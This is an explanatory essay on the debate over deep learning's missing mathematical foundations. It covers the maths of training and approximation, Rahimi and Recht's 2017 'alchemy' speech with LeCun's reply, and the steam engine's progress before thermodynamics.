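# Why deep learning lacks a rigorous mathematical foundation: the "alchemy" critique and the debate over whether theory is needed

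## What a theory of deep learning would have to provide

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers. Chatbots, image generators and speech recognition all use it. Engineers found most of its methods by trying things and keeping what worked. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a theory is on its way but concedes that theory plays little part in daily practice. Networks work better than the available mathematics can guarantee or explain. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and the best-known dispute dates from December 2017, when Ali Rahimi told the field's largest conference that machine learning had become alchemy. Much of the dispute concerns rigor, which means holding claims to a strict standard of proof or controlled experiment.

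### A network and its training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its parameters or weights. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The output might be a single number, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, writes the simplest useful network, with one layer of units between input and output, as

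f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Each unit j multiplies the inputs by its own weights wⱼ, adds the results and a constant bⱼ, and passes the total through a fixed function σ whose graph is not a straight line. A popular σ, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is a weighted sum of the units' results. A deep network feeds the results of one layer into the next, often dozens of times. If the graph of σ were a straight line, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear formula. The arrangement of layers and operations is called the architecture, and engineers fix it before training starts.

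Training sets the parameters. Engineers collect examples with known answers and choose a loss, a number measuring how wrong the network's outputs are (the average squared error, for instance). A computer then works out the gradient: for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and then does the same again, perhaps a million times. In symbols, with θ for the whole list of parameters,

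θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where η, the learning rate, is the size of the step. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, meaning a setting that people or an automatic search choose and that training does not learn. The number of layers is another. In practice each step usually uses a small random batch of examples, which is cheaper than using all of them.

A network could score perfectly on its training examples by memorizing them, so engineers hold some examples back as a test set and measure the finished network on those.

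### Three questions, and a model that answers them

For a trained network to be useful, three separate things have to go right, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, insists on keeping them apart. Some setting of the parameters must come close to the function one wants (approximation). Training must find such a setting, or one about as good (optimization). And the network must go on performing well on data outside the training set (generalization). Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, put the three into one inequality. Leaving out a factor of two, it reads:

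excess error ≤ approximation error + statistical error + optimization error

Excess error is how much worse the trained network does than the best possible predictor. Approximation error is how much worse the best network the architecture allows does than that predictor. Statistical error is the largest possible gap between a network's loss on a finite sample and its loss over all possible data. Optimization error is the gap between the training loss reached and the lowest one available. A guarantee of low excess error needs all three of these other errors to be small at once for the same network. This is difficult because making a network much larger reduces the approximation error but, in the usual proofs, increases the statistical error.

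Linear regression shows what a full set of answers looks like. It predicts a quantity from a straight-line formula, say the rent of a flat from its size, its floor and its distance from the centre. On approximation there is no mystery: the model can represent straight-line relationships and nothing else. On optimization, the squared loss is convex, which means bowl-shaped, with no false bottoms in which a search could get stuck. No search is even necessary, because Ye derives the lowest point directly:

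θ* = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

Here X is the table of inputs and Y the list of answers, and the solution is unique so long as the examples are numerous and varied enough. On generalization, the average excess error is at most s²d/n, a textbook bound that *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) takes as its starting point. The number of coefficients is d, the number of examples is n, and s² is the variance of the noise in the answers. With 10 coefficients and 1,000 examples, the price of having to learn from data is 1% of the noise variance. (This version of the bound covers fresh measurements at the same inputs. For new inputs drawn at random, one needs some further conditions.)

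### What breaks in a deep network

Even a very small deep network can have a nonconvex loss. Consider a network with two weights in a row and no nonlinearity between them, f(x) = a·w·x, trained to learn f(x) = x. Up to a constant, its loss is (aw − 1)². The loss is zero at a = 2, w = ½ and at a = ½, w = 2. If the loss were convex, the point halfway between these two minima would also be a minimum, but at that point, a = w = 1.25, the loss is about 0.32. Gradient descent can also get stuck. If it starts at a = w = 0, it never moves, because both parts of the gradient are zero there, although the loss is 1. Multiplying layers together is enough to cause these problems, and real networks multiply many layers. Zhao points out that for losses of this general kind, finding the global minimum is computationally hard, and where the search ends can depend on the starting weights, the step size and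 chance.

The toy network is also overparameterized, meaning it has more parameters than it needs. Every pair with aw = 1 fits perfectly, but this is harmless because all those pairs compute the same function. In a large network, two parameter settings can give the same outputs on every training example but different outputs on almost every other input. Both settings have the same training loss, so the outcome depends on the path that training took. The usual formula for linear regression also fails once coefficients outnumber examples, because XᵀX has no inverse. For overparameterized networks, the standard bounds on generalization become too weak to be useful.

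A theory of deep learning would also need realistic assumptions about the data. The guarantee for linear regression assumes that the answers come from a straight line plus noise, and nobody has a comparable formula for photographs or English prose. A theorem that holds for every possible source of data can guarantee little, because it has to cover perverse sources too. Assuming a convenient source avoids this problem, but the resulting theorem may not apply to photographs at all.

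Mathematicians have made progress by simplifying or restricting the problem. Many analyses set the optimization error to zero, which assumes that training finds the best parameters. Jiao and colleagues present guarantees covering all three errors, but for a purpose-built architecture of many small networks side by side, trained by a variant of gradient descent that keeps the parameters within set limits. They list reducing the dependence on particular architectures as an open problem. Other work studies extremely wide networks, scaled so that the parameters barely move from their starting values. Such a network behaves much like linear regression on a fixed set of features, and its training error provably shrinks at an exponential rate. However, the proofs can require huge widths, and fixed features are a poor model of networks whose internal features change as they learn.

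### What the universal approximation theorem proves

The theorem most often cited in defence of neural networks concerns only approximation. *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Cybenko, 1989) and *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) present versions of it, and *From MLP universality to ConvNet Universality* (Peyré, 2026) gives a clean modern statement. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance ε > 0, there is a network with a single hidden layer of finite width whose output stays within ε of that function everywhere on the set. The result holds for every continuous activation function σ that is not a polynomial, including the ReLU.

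With one input, a unit that switches from 0 to 1 at some threshold adds a step to the output, and enough steps make a staircase that follows any curve. If the curve never climbs or falls faster than a rate ρ, steps of width ε/ρ keep the error within ε, so about ρ/ε of them cover the interval from 0 to 1. With d inputs, the same construction has to fill a d-dimensional cube with about (ρ/ε)ᵈ boxes. If ρ/ε is 10, one input takes 10 boxes, but a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784 inputs and takes 10⁷⁸⁴, so the network in this proof, which is a lookup table, could never be built for such images.

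Cybenko wrote that he had "focused only on existence" and strongly suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". Functions with more structure can need far fewer. Barron proved in 1993 that if a function does not oscillate too rapidly, in a sense his theorem makes precise, a network with k units can reduce the squared error in proportion to 1/k, without a grid of boxes. But this theorem too shows only that such a network exists, not that gradient descent will find one or that a network fitted to a finite sample will resemble it. Universality can hardly be the reason that networks succeed, since polynomials can also approximate every continuous function on such a set and have not had the same practical success.

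Hornik and colleagues drew the bolder conclusion that the successes of neural networks were not flukes, and that any failure had to come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the inputs do not fully determine. This is correct, but these three causes cover nearly everything that goes wrong in practice.

### How large a step gradient descent can take

Optimization has a small calculation of its own, and a good deal of the argument over theory comes back to it. Suppose there is one parameter x with best value x*, and the loss is quadratic:

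L(x) = ½λ(x − x*)²

The number λ is the curvature, which measures how sharply the valley bends. The gradient is λ(x − x*), so one step of gradient descent replaces x with x − ηλ(x − x*). Subtract x* from both sides and the new error is

(1 − ηλ) × the old error

Every step multiplies the error by the same factor. If ηλ equals 1, a single step reaches the answer. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots but ends closer to the answer.

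Both very low and very high curvature cause problems. If η = 1 and λ = 0.00001, the valley is very flat. Each step multiplies the error by 0.99999, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 230,000 steps, and someone watching the loss would probably conclude that training had finished. If λ = 3 with the same η, each step multiplies the error by −2. The parameter jumps from one side of the valley to the other and the error doubles each time, reaching 1,024 times its original size after ten steps. The error grows whenever λ is greater than 2/η.

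A neural network's loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others, but plain gradient descent uses the same learning rate, η, for all of them. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* with a quadratic whose curvatures are 20 and 1. Each step multiplies the error in a direction by 1 minus η times the curvature. At η = 0.09 the two factors are −0.8 and 0.91, so both errors shrink. At η = 0.11 they are −1.2 and 0.89, so the error grows in the steep direction while it still shrinks in the flat one. The largest curvature therefore limits the learning rate, which makes progress slow in flat directions. If the curvatures are 1 and 0.00001, η must stay below 2, and reducing the error in the flat direction tenfold takes at least about 115,000 steps.

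Using the limit on a real network requires knowing its sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss at the current parameters. In the early 1990s, LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter's *Automatic Learning Rate Maximization by On-Line Estimation of the Hessian's Eigenvectors* described choosing the learning rate as one of the most "crucial and expert-intensive" parts of training. It gave a way to estimate the sharpness with little computation, by slightly changing the weights and comparing gradients. In a digit-reading network with only 1,278 free parameters, the estimates ranged from 80 to 250, depending on the random starting weights. By the 2/λ rule, the largest safe step would therefore range from 0.025 down to 0.008.

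Traditional proofs that gradient descent converges assume that the learning rate η stays below 2/λ throughout training, where λ is the sharpness of the loss. *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (2022) acknowledges that in practice the sharpness is unknown and people set η by trial and error. A network's loss is also only approximately quadratic, and only near the current parameters. Large networks often cross the limit and keep learning, and according to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), researchers were still looking for the mechanism.

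### Guarantees, predictive laws and explanations

People who argue about whether deep learning needs a theory often mean different things by "theory". Some mean a guarantee, a proved statement about what a method will do. For example, a knockout tournament with 64 players must take exactly 63 matches, because each match eliminates one player and all but one must be eliminated. Others mean a predictive law, a formula that forecasts measurements. The spring in a kitchen scale stretches twice as far under twice the weight, and a cook can rely on this without knowing why. Still others mean an explanation, a tested account of why a method works. Bread rises because yeast gives off gas, and a baker can test this by killing the yeast with boiling water and seeing that the dough stays flat.

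A theory can provide a guarantee, a forecast or an explanation without providing the other two. Astronomers could forecast the positions of the planets from Kepler's laws for decades before Newton explained why the laws held. The baker's explanation does not give the height of the loaf. The universal approximation theorem is a guarantee, but no one can use it to forecast the accuracy of a particular network. The factor 1 − ηλ is unusual because it provides all three, though only for quadratic losses. It is proved, it forecasts the number of steps, and it explains the blow-up when the step is too large.

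Simon and colleagues argue that neural networks are hard to explain because they are complex, even though no part of them is hidden. They list the ingredients of a deep learning system as the architecture, the data, the task (expressed by the loss) and the learning rule. A researcher can record every weight and gradient at every step, change one thing, and rerun the whole experiment, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But each weight's gradient depends nonlinearly on the other weights and on the data, and there may be billions of weights. A few lines of algebra show what training will do to the two-weight network above from any starting point, but no one can do that algebra for a large network.

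## The 2017 alchemy speech and LeCun's reply

NeurIPS, the main machine learning conference, gives a Test of Time award to a paper that has lasted about a decade. In 2017, when the conference was still called NIPS, the award went to Ali Rahimi, by then at Google, and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley. They wrote the acceptance speech together and Rahimi delivered it. The text appeared on Recht's blog as *Reflections on Random Kitchen Sinks*. The speech is known for the word "alchemy", but it begins with the prize-winning paper, whose own theory did not explain its results.

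### A method that outran its proof

In 2007 the leading alternatives to neural networks included kernel machines. A kernel k(x, y) is a formula that scores how similar two inputs are, and a kernel machine makes its prediction by comparing a new input with the training examples:

f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

For the standard versions, finding the coefficients cᵢ is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. However, the usual methods require a lot of computation because they work with a table of similarities between every pair of examples. Rahimi and Recht estimated in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* that training on half a million examples might take days on the most powerful workstation.

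They replaced the kernel with random waves. Draw a direction ω at random, and compute cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x) for every input. For any two inputs, school trigonometry gives

cos(ω·x) cos(ω·y) + sin(ω·x) sin(ω·y) = cos(ω·(x − y))

If the kernel depends only on the difference x − y and is properly scaled, Bochner's theorem guarantees a distribution for ω under which the right-hand side equals k(x, y) on average. Averaging over D draws therefore approximates the kernel, leaving a form of linear regression on the new columns of cosines and sines. *How does a random kitchen sink work?* (2018) reprints a version that the authors wrote in five lines of MATLAB. The method amounts to a neural network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, so training sets only the output weights.

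How many draws does this take? The 2007 paper proves a bound on the worst error over all pairs of points in the region containing the data:

P(worst error ≥ ε) ≤ 256 (R/ε)² exp(−Dε² / (4(d + 2)))

Here d is the number of inputs, and R is the diameter of the region times a measure of how sharply the kernel curves. Take 21 inputs, a tolerance ε of 0.1 and a favourable R of 1. The right-hand side stays above 1, and so rules nothing out, until D reaches about 93,000. On a dataset with 21 inputs, Rahimi and Recht used 300. Their results against exact kernel machines were as follows:

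| Dataset | Training examples | Draws (D) | Random features: error, time | Exact kernel machine: error, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 6,500 | 300 | 3.6%, 20 seconds | 11%, 31 seconds |
| Census | 18,000 | 500 | 5%, 36 seconds | 9%, 13 minutes |
| Adult | 32,000 | 500 | 14.9%, 9 seconds | 15.1%, 7 minutes |
| Forest Cover | 522,000 | 5,000 | 11.6%, 71 minutes | 2.2%, 44 hours |

The method did badly on Forest Cover even with 5,000 draws, though a second kind of random feature in the same paper did much better there. In each of the first three rows, the approximation has a lower error than what it approximates, which is hard to explain if the method works by approximating a kernel well.

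Rahimi admitted on stage that the bound called for tens of thousands of random features when a few hundred had been enough. Part of the gap arises because the bound covers every pair of points at once. For a single pair chosen in advance, a simpler inequality in the same paper needs only about 1,060 draws to keep the error below 0.1 with 99% confidence. Sutherland and Schneider (2015), in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features*, tightened the bound but still called the quality of the approximation "not well understood". The approximation was arguably the wrong thing to study, though. Rahimi and Recht (2008), in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, dropped the kernel and bounded the test error directly, in terms of the size of the dataset and the number of random functions. In the speech, Rahimi partly credited this to the "rigor police", his name for the theorists whose questions he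 and Recht had dreaded at the conference.

A footnote in the 2007 paper shows what Rahimi meant by rigor better than either theorem does, though the tests it describes required no mathematics. Rahimi and Recht reproduced the 6.2% error reported for a rival method, the Core Vector Machine, on a dataset of network intrusions. When they shuffled the training examples and trained again, the error rose to 18%. With the examples in their original order, changing one setting by 15% raised the error to 49%.

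### What Rahimi said about alchemy

Rahimi argued that by 2017 the field had lost this habit of checking, and machine learning had become alchemy. He acknowledged that "Alchemy worked", as quoted in Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, since alchemists invented metallurgy, medicines, textile dyes and modern glass-making. But they also believed that leeches cured diseases and that base metals could become gold. Practitioners of such a craft cannot easily tell which of their beliefs are true.

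Rahimi was content with alchemy for photo-sharing, but he worried that the same methods had moved into health care and civil debate. Synced (2017), a technology news site, recorded the spoken version, in which he added elections to the list and asked for systems built on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge". This argument about stakes gives a reason to want more understanding in some applications than in others, but it leaves open whether that understanding should come from proofs or experiments. LeCun's reply did not address this argument.

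According to *Science*, the audience applauded for 40 seconds.

### The two-layer demonstration

Most of the speech's evidence concerned gradient descent. Rahimi suggested that when a network fails to train, the people who built it blame themselves, though the optimizer is often at fault. His example was about the simplest deep network there is, with two layers and no nonlinearity. Its output is W₁W₂x, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. The correct outputs were Ax for a fixed matrix A, so the network had to learn W₁W₂ = A. A perfect solution existed, and the data had no noise.

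The matrix A is badly conditioned by design. The condition number of a matrix is the most it stretches any vector divided by the least. For a loss, it is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, and a high ratio makes gradient descent slow. Grosse shows in *A Toy Model*, his course notes on neural network training, that for quadratics the number of steps grows in proportion to the condition number. If the ratio is 100,000 and the learning rate is close to the largest safe value, 3,000 steps remove only about 11% of the loss in the flattest direction.

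*Gradient Descent Doesn't Find a Local Minimum*, a published notebook, uses a problem with six inputs, ten outputs and 1,000 examples. It runs gradient descent at four learning rates and Adam, a popular optimizer that adapts the step size separately for every parameter, at four more, for 3,000 steps each. The loss drops by a few orders of magnitude and then levels off well above zero. More data would not have helped, because minimizing the expected loss over all possible inputs gave similar curves.

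They then tried Levenberg-Marquardt, a method that Gavin (2026), in *The Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm for nonlinear least squares curve-fitting problems*, dates to the early 1960s. Suppose the weights change by small amounts δW₁ and δW₂. The new output is

(W₁ + δW₁)(W₂ + δW₂)x ≈ W₁W₂x + (δW₁W₂ + W₁δW₂)x

where the approximation drops the product of the two small changes. What is left is linear in the changes, so ordinary least squares finds the best ones directly. The notebook moves the weights a fraction of the way there, 0.05 or 0.2, and repeats. Near the solution, a fraction of 0.2 removes about a fifth of the remaining error at every step, in steep and flat directions alike, so ten steps or so cut the error to a tenth. In the demonstration this method reached the solution that gradient descent had missed.

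It fairly demonstrates that a stalled loss curve can mislead, but it is weaker as advice about optimizers. The toy network has only 96 weights, so the notebook can solve a least-squares problem with 96 unknowns and 10,000 equations at every step. Nobody can do this as directly with a billion weights. Gradient descent is slow in flat directions, but each step takes relatively little computation.

### The authors' corrections

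Six days after the speech was posted, Rahimi and Recht published *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). A colleague had pointed out that their condition number, 10²⁰, seemed high. They reran the demonstration with 10⁵ and reported similar behaviour.

Judging by the notebook, neither number is right. Its code fills a table of ten rows and six columns with random numbers, then multiplies the rows by evenly spaced factors from 1 to 100,000 (1, 11,112, 22,223 and so on). Nine of the ten factors lie within a factor of nine of one another, and nine random rows are more than enough to determine how a matrix with six columns behaves. The actual condition number is therefore probably in the tens or low hundreds. Much of the difficulty may come from the size of the entries, since the weights start at around 1 and have to multiply out to values near 100,000. The code also scores Levenberg-Marquardt incorrectly,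 squaring the sum of the errors instead of summing their squares, so positive and negative errors can cancel. Gradient descent still failed on a small problem at every learning rate in the notebook, but the experiment does not isolate bad conditioning as the cause.

A second correction concerned an example from a colleague named Boris, whose training had broken after a change in how the software rounded numbers. Rahimi had presented this as a sign of how fragile gradient descent is, but the cause turned out to be a software bug. The optimizer Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradients. At each step it multiplies the old average by a number β₂, usually 0.999, and adds 1 − β₂ times the new squared gradient. The new rounding turned 0.999 into 1, so new gradients no longer changed the average, and a correction that divides by 1 − β₂ᵗ at step t divided by zero. This could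 happen in bfloat16, a low-precision number format in which the values on either side of 0.999 are about 0.996 and 1. Cutting off the extra digits gives 0.996, which works, but rounding to the nearest value gives 1.

The authors stood by two other examples, in which changing only the order in which numbers were added led gradient descent to very different solutions. They also regretted that Rahimi, panicking on stage, had skipped a sentence admiring batch normalization, a standard training technique he used in the speech as an example of something nobody understood.

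The addendum's argument about gradient descent is better than the demonstration's. Practitioners adjust architectures until gradient descent or Adam can train them, and discard those that will not train, so the surviving networks suit those optimizers. An optimizer that lowers the training error faster can then give a worse test error. If this is right, the success of gradient descent on today's networks is partly a selection effect, and an engineer cannot swap in a new optimizer and expect the rest of the system to work as before.

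Two months later, *Gradient descent with identity initialization* (2018) gave a small theorem about networks much like the one in the speech. It studies linear networks of any depth in which every layer starts as the identity, passing its input through unchanged. If the target matrix is symmetric and stretches every direction by a positive factor, a suitable version of gradient descent succeeds in a number of steps at most polynomial in the depth and the condition number. If a symmetric target flips some direction, a class of such methods fails. The two-weight network from earlier shows why. Suppose it starts at a = w = 1 and is trained to learn f(x) = −x. The two weights receive identical gradients and stay equal, so their product is always a square and can never reach −1.

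### LeCun's objections

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the speech entertaining and its message insulting, then added, "But never mind that: It's wrong!"

LeCun wrote that engineering artifacts have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope preceded optics, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics, and the airplane preceded flight aerodynamics. He also cited radio and the computer. The steam engine may not fit this pattern. He argued that theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena and have no reason to take on a complicated one until it matters in practice. On this view, a gap between practice and theory is to be expected in a young and successful field.

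LeCun also argued that the speech was dangerous. He complained that the machine learning community had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, "despite ample empirical evidence that they worked very well in many situations". Because the loss of a neural network is nonconvex, nobody could guarantee that training would converge, so researchers moved to convex methods that they could prove things about. LeCun listed "1957-style random feature methods" among these, a dig at the paper that had just won the prize.

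LeCun wrote that working only with methods one can analyze is like looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. He agreed that the field needed better understanding, but argued that if Rahimi was unhappy with the state of the theory, he should work on it. Blaming practitioners for the lack of theory, he wrote, was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz". He pointed out that he had spent years bringing deep learning researchers and mathematicians together, and was organizing another workshop for both groups in February 2018.

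The lost decade is the most serious of these points because, if LeCun is right, a demand for guarantees steered the field away from the methods that later worked best. But his post gives no evidence that this demand was the main cause, and small datasets and slow computers must also have made neural networks less attractive. Random features are also an awkward example for him, because although they were convex and came with a theorem, the theorem did not explain why they worked so well. Rahimi and Recht used them anyway and looked for the explanation afterwards, which is roughly what LeCun recommends.

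The speech had not asked anyone to give up methods without guarantees. In his brief *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that a colleague, Moritz Hardt, had told him a year earlier to fix the problem himself. He had tried with a small group and found the task overwhelming, so the speech was a plea for help. He also respected the alchemical approach, which he thought sped everyone up, and wrote that "Math for math's sake won't help." He saw the problem as one of pedagogy. LeCun had built good intuitions by running more experiments than almost anyone, but newcomers could not acquire them because researchers described whole models and never their small parts. Rahimi wanted the people with these intuitions to write them down as simple experiments and simple theorems.

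### Better experiments, or more mathematics?

The addendum says that the most important part of rigor is "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories", and notes that the speech mentioned experiments several times and theorems hardly at all. It objects to reducing experiments to beating benchmarks or "trying things until they work", and calls for experiments like those of a physicist, who controls the conditions to find a cause. It does not ask researchers to invent less, only to put more effort into justification and to offer "because it worked" as a last resort.

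Of the three kinds of theory, Rahimi and Recht were mainly asking for explanations, while LeCun was mainly resisting a demand for guarantees. A researcher can easily agree that explanations are needed and still refuse to require guarantees.

People remember the speech as a call for mathematics partly because of its wording. The "rigor police" it named were theorists, and Rahimi told a room full of engineers that he missed them. The addendum explains that the phrase stood for one's own inner critic and concedes, "Oh boy did that terminology backfire." Synced also encouraged the mathematical reading by reporting that Rahimi was concerned about a "lack of theoretical understanding". The field's vocabulary probably contributed too, since researchers used similar words to mean formal mathematics and would naturally hear "rigor" as "proof". In an interview in *Embracing empiricism* (Scallan, 2026),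 the researcher Jonathan Frankle recalls applying for academic jobs with an experimental study of neural networks and being asked whether he planned to do anything "principled", which he understood as code for formal mathematics.

In *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár judged that LeCun had argued against points Rahimi never made. He took a different position from both men, accepting methods that lack a theory but not sloppy evaluation. He wrote that researchers go through many failed runs and manual adjustments before a new idea suddenly works, then report the run that looks best. He compared this to testing many hypotheses and publishing only the winner. If someone tries 20 useless changes, and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look like an improvement.

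Huszár also complained that he had more than once found a theoretical flaw in a published method and been told that the method worked in practice. When he criticized scheduled sampling, a way of training networks that generate sequences such as sentences, its defenders pointed out that it had won a benchmark competition. He thought it was a problem if a method worked for reasons other than the ones its inventors gave, presumably because nobody can then say when it will stop working. LeCun had pointed out that researchers in the 1990s unfairly dismissed neural networks for lacking theoretical guarantees, and Huszár added that by 2017 reviewers were unfairly dismissing ideas for lacking record-breaking results. He thought the original paper on generative adversarial networks, an influential way of producing images, would by then have been unpublishable because its images didn't look good enough.

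The theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak responded to LeCun's street light metaphor in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (Windows on Theory, 2018). He granted LeCun's point about practice. Jack Edmonds, in the paper that defined polynomial time (the usual theoretical standard for a fast algorithm), had himself warned against letting a strict standard hold back useful algorithms that fail it or have not yet been shown to meet it. But Barak thought the metaphor assumed the wrong goal. Someone who wants the keys should look where they fell, but someone who wants to know the terrain can sensibly start where the light is good and then put up more lights.

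This seems right, and it means the defence depends on new lights actually going up. The theorem about flipped directions is true of linear networks, and it takes further work to find out whether anything similar happens in networks that people use. A reader of Barak's blog added that benchmarks are a street light too. Tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it, which suggests that benchmarks miss important things.

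### After the exchange

Neither side changed its position much. In a *Science* article of May 2018 (excerpted on the blogs MindBlog, 2018, and Awesome Capital, 2018), LeCun worried that too much effort on understanding would slow innovation. "It's not alchemy, it's engineering," he said. "Engineering is messy." Recht answered that the field needed both kinds of work, and recommended reducing hard problems to toy versions, as physicists do. By then Rahimi, D. Sculley and other colleagues had proposed specific standards for experiments. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton held a workshop called "Deep Learning: Alchemy or Science?", and LeCun sat on the institute's panel *The Epistemology of Deep Learning*.

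Recht's later remarks make it hard to describe him as a champion of mathematics. He has written that in control engineering "real robustness gets added in with engineering expertise rather than mathematical rigor". A 2026 tutorial at ICML, another leading machine learning conference, quotes him as doubting that optimization theory "helps us do anything".

Frankle thinks the field has become much more accepting of experiment, although he still gets into some trouble, typically with older faculty, when he argues for it on visits to universities. His purely experimental work was controversial in 2018, but by 2026, he told Scallan, "everything is empirical and we have no other approach". It is less clear that Rahimi and Recht got the experiments they wanted. Frankle now finds himself old-fashioned for asking how anyone knows that a system is good, while younger students would rather build it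 and see whether people use it.

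## Steam engines, aircraft and alchemy: does practice come before theory?

LeCun argued against Rahimi partly by claiming that engineers have usually built things first and understood them later. The steam engine is the best of his examples to check, because its builders recorded how much coal it burned. One can trace how much coal each improvement saved and what its inventor knew at the time.

### The steam engine before thermodynamics

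Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, installed his first commercial engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down into the vacuum. Newcomen had no theory of heat, but in the 1650s Otto von Guericke had shown that the atmosphere could push a piston into an evacuated cylinder hard enough to lift heavy weights. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018) describes Newcomen's engine as a machine for repeating that experiment, with the mine water as the weight. It is uncertain how much of this science Newcomen had read. Visualizing Energy's *Maximum efficiencies of engines and turbines, 1700-2000* estimates that his engine turned about 0.5% of the coal's energy into useful work.

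Engineers compared engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine raised by one foot for each bushel of coal. In 1769 John Smeaton calculated an average duty of 5.59 million for fifteen engines near Newcastle, according to William Pole's *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine*. He then built an experimental engine at his home in Leeds and ran 130 tests on it, varying one factor at a time: the load on the piston, the timing of the valves, the shape of the water nozzle, the type of coal (Masterton, 2024, *Smeaton vs Watt*). The full-size engine that resulted from this work, at Long Benton colliery, was 25% more efficient than any before it, according to the Science Museum Group's *Atmospheric Engine by John Smeaton, 1772*. Smeaton had no theory of heat engines either. He was doing what machine learning researchers call hyperparameter tuning, but he changed one factor at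 a time and kept good records.

James Watt made most of this work obsolete within a few years. He made instruments for Glasgow College, which gave him a model Newcomen engine to repair in 1763. The engine ran for a few strokes and then stopped. Watt found that each stroke used several times the cylinder's volume in steam, because most of the steam went into reheating metal that the cold water had just cooled. The waste was easy to see in the model because its cylinder was unusually thick for its size.

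Watt also led steam into cold water until the water boiled, and found that the volume had grown by only a sixth. The steam had therefore brought six times its own weight of water to the boil. If the water started at about 50°F, it warmed by about 162 degrees. Each pound of steam then gave up enough heat to warm a pound of water by 6 × 162 = 972 degrees, if water could get that hot without boiling. This is very close to the modern figure. Joseph Black, a professor at the college, explained to him that this was latent heat, which water absorbs when it turns to steam, without getting any hotter, and gives back when the steam condenses.

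One of Black's students later claimed that Watt owed his invention to Black's teaching. Watt denied this in *History of the origin of Mr Watt's improvements on the steam-engine*, where he wrote that the theory of latent heat "did not lead to the improvements I afterwards made", though it helped him calculate how much cold water an engine needed. The invention depended on simpler facts, that steam condenses on cold surfaces and that water in a vacuum boils far below its usual boiling point. If the cylinder stayed hot, the condensed water would boil again and spoil the vacuum, but cooling the cylinder at every stroke wasted steam. In 1765 Watt saw that the steam could condense in a separate vessel, which stayed cold while the cylinder stayed hot.

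The University of Houston's *Watt and Black* goes too far in treating the episode as evidence that invention must come before understanding. Watt lacked a theory of engines, but he had plenty of experimental results. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021) points out that the fact about boiling in a vacuum came from the experiments of William Cullen, Black's mentor. Watt himself had measured the heat capacities of iron, copper and some kinds of wood, the volume of steam compared with water, and the pressure of steam at various temperatures.

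Smeaton tested two of Watt's engines around 1778 and, according to Pole, concluded that they did double the duty of his own. Progress then continued for decades in Cornwall, where coal was expensive. From 1811 the Cornish mine owners paid for a monthly publication that listed the duty and design of each engine, so that engineers could copy whatever worked. It resembled a machine learning leaderboard, except that it included technical details along with the scores.

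| Engines | Duty (millions) | Rough share of the coal's heat |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engines near Newcastle, 1769 average | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Smeaton's engine at Long Benton, 1770s | 9.5 | 1% |
| Watt engines in Cornwall, 1793 average | 19.6 | 2% |
| Cornish engine at a London waterworks, about 1839 | 90.8 | 9–10% |

The last column is based on the assumption that a bushel of coal gives off about 900 million foot-pounds of heat. On these figures, engineers improved the engine sixteenfold before anyone had a usable theory of it, so LeCun is right that practice came first in this case.

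### What thermodynamics added

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot complained, in *Reflections on the motive power of heat*, that attempts to improve the steam engine were still "directed almost by chance". He asked whether its efficiency had a limit. Carnot thought of heat as a fluid that did work by falling from a hot body to a cold one, as water does in a mill. He imagined an ideal engine that could also run backwards, using work to return the heat to the hot body. If another engine got more work out of the same fall of heat, it could drive the ideal engine backwards, return all the heat to the hot body, and have work left over. This would be perpetual motion, so no such engine can exist, whether it runs on steam, air or anything else.

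Heat is not a fluid, and around 1850 William Thomson and Rudolf Clausius repaired the argument. In its modern form the limit is

efficiency ≤ 1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. Steam at atmospheric pressure has a temperature of 373 kelvin. With a condenser at 313 kelvin (40°C), the limit is 16%. Water under a pressure of 160 pounds per square inch boils at about 458 kelvin, which raises the limit to 32%. High pressure helps because it lets the steam get hotter. Engineers who thought of steam as something that pushes, like water on a wheel, had no way to see this.

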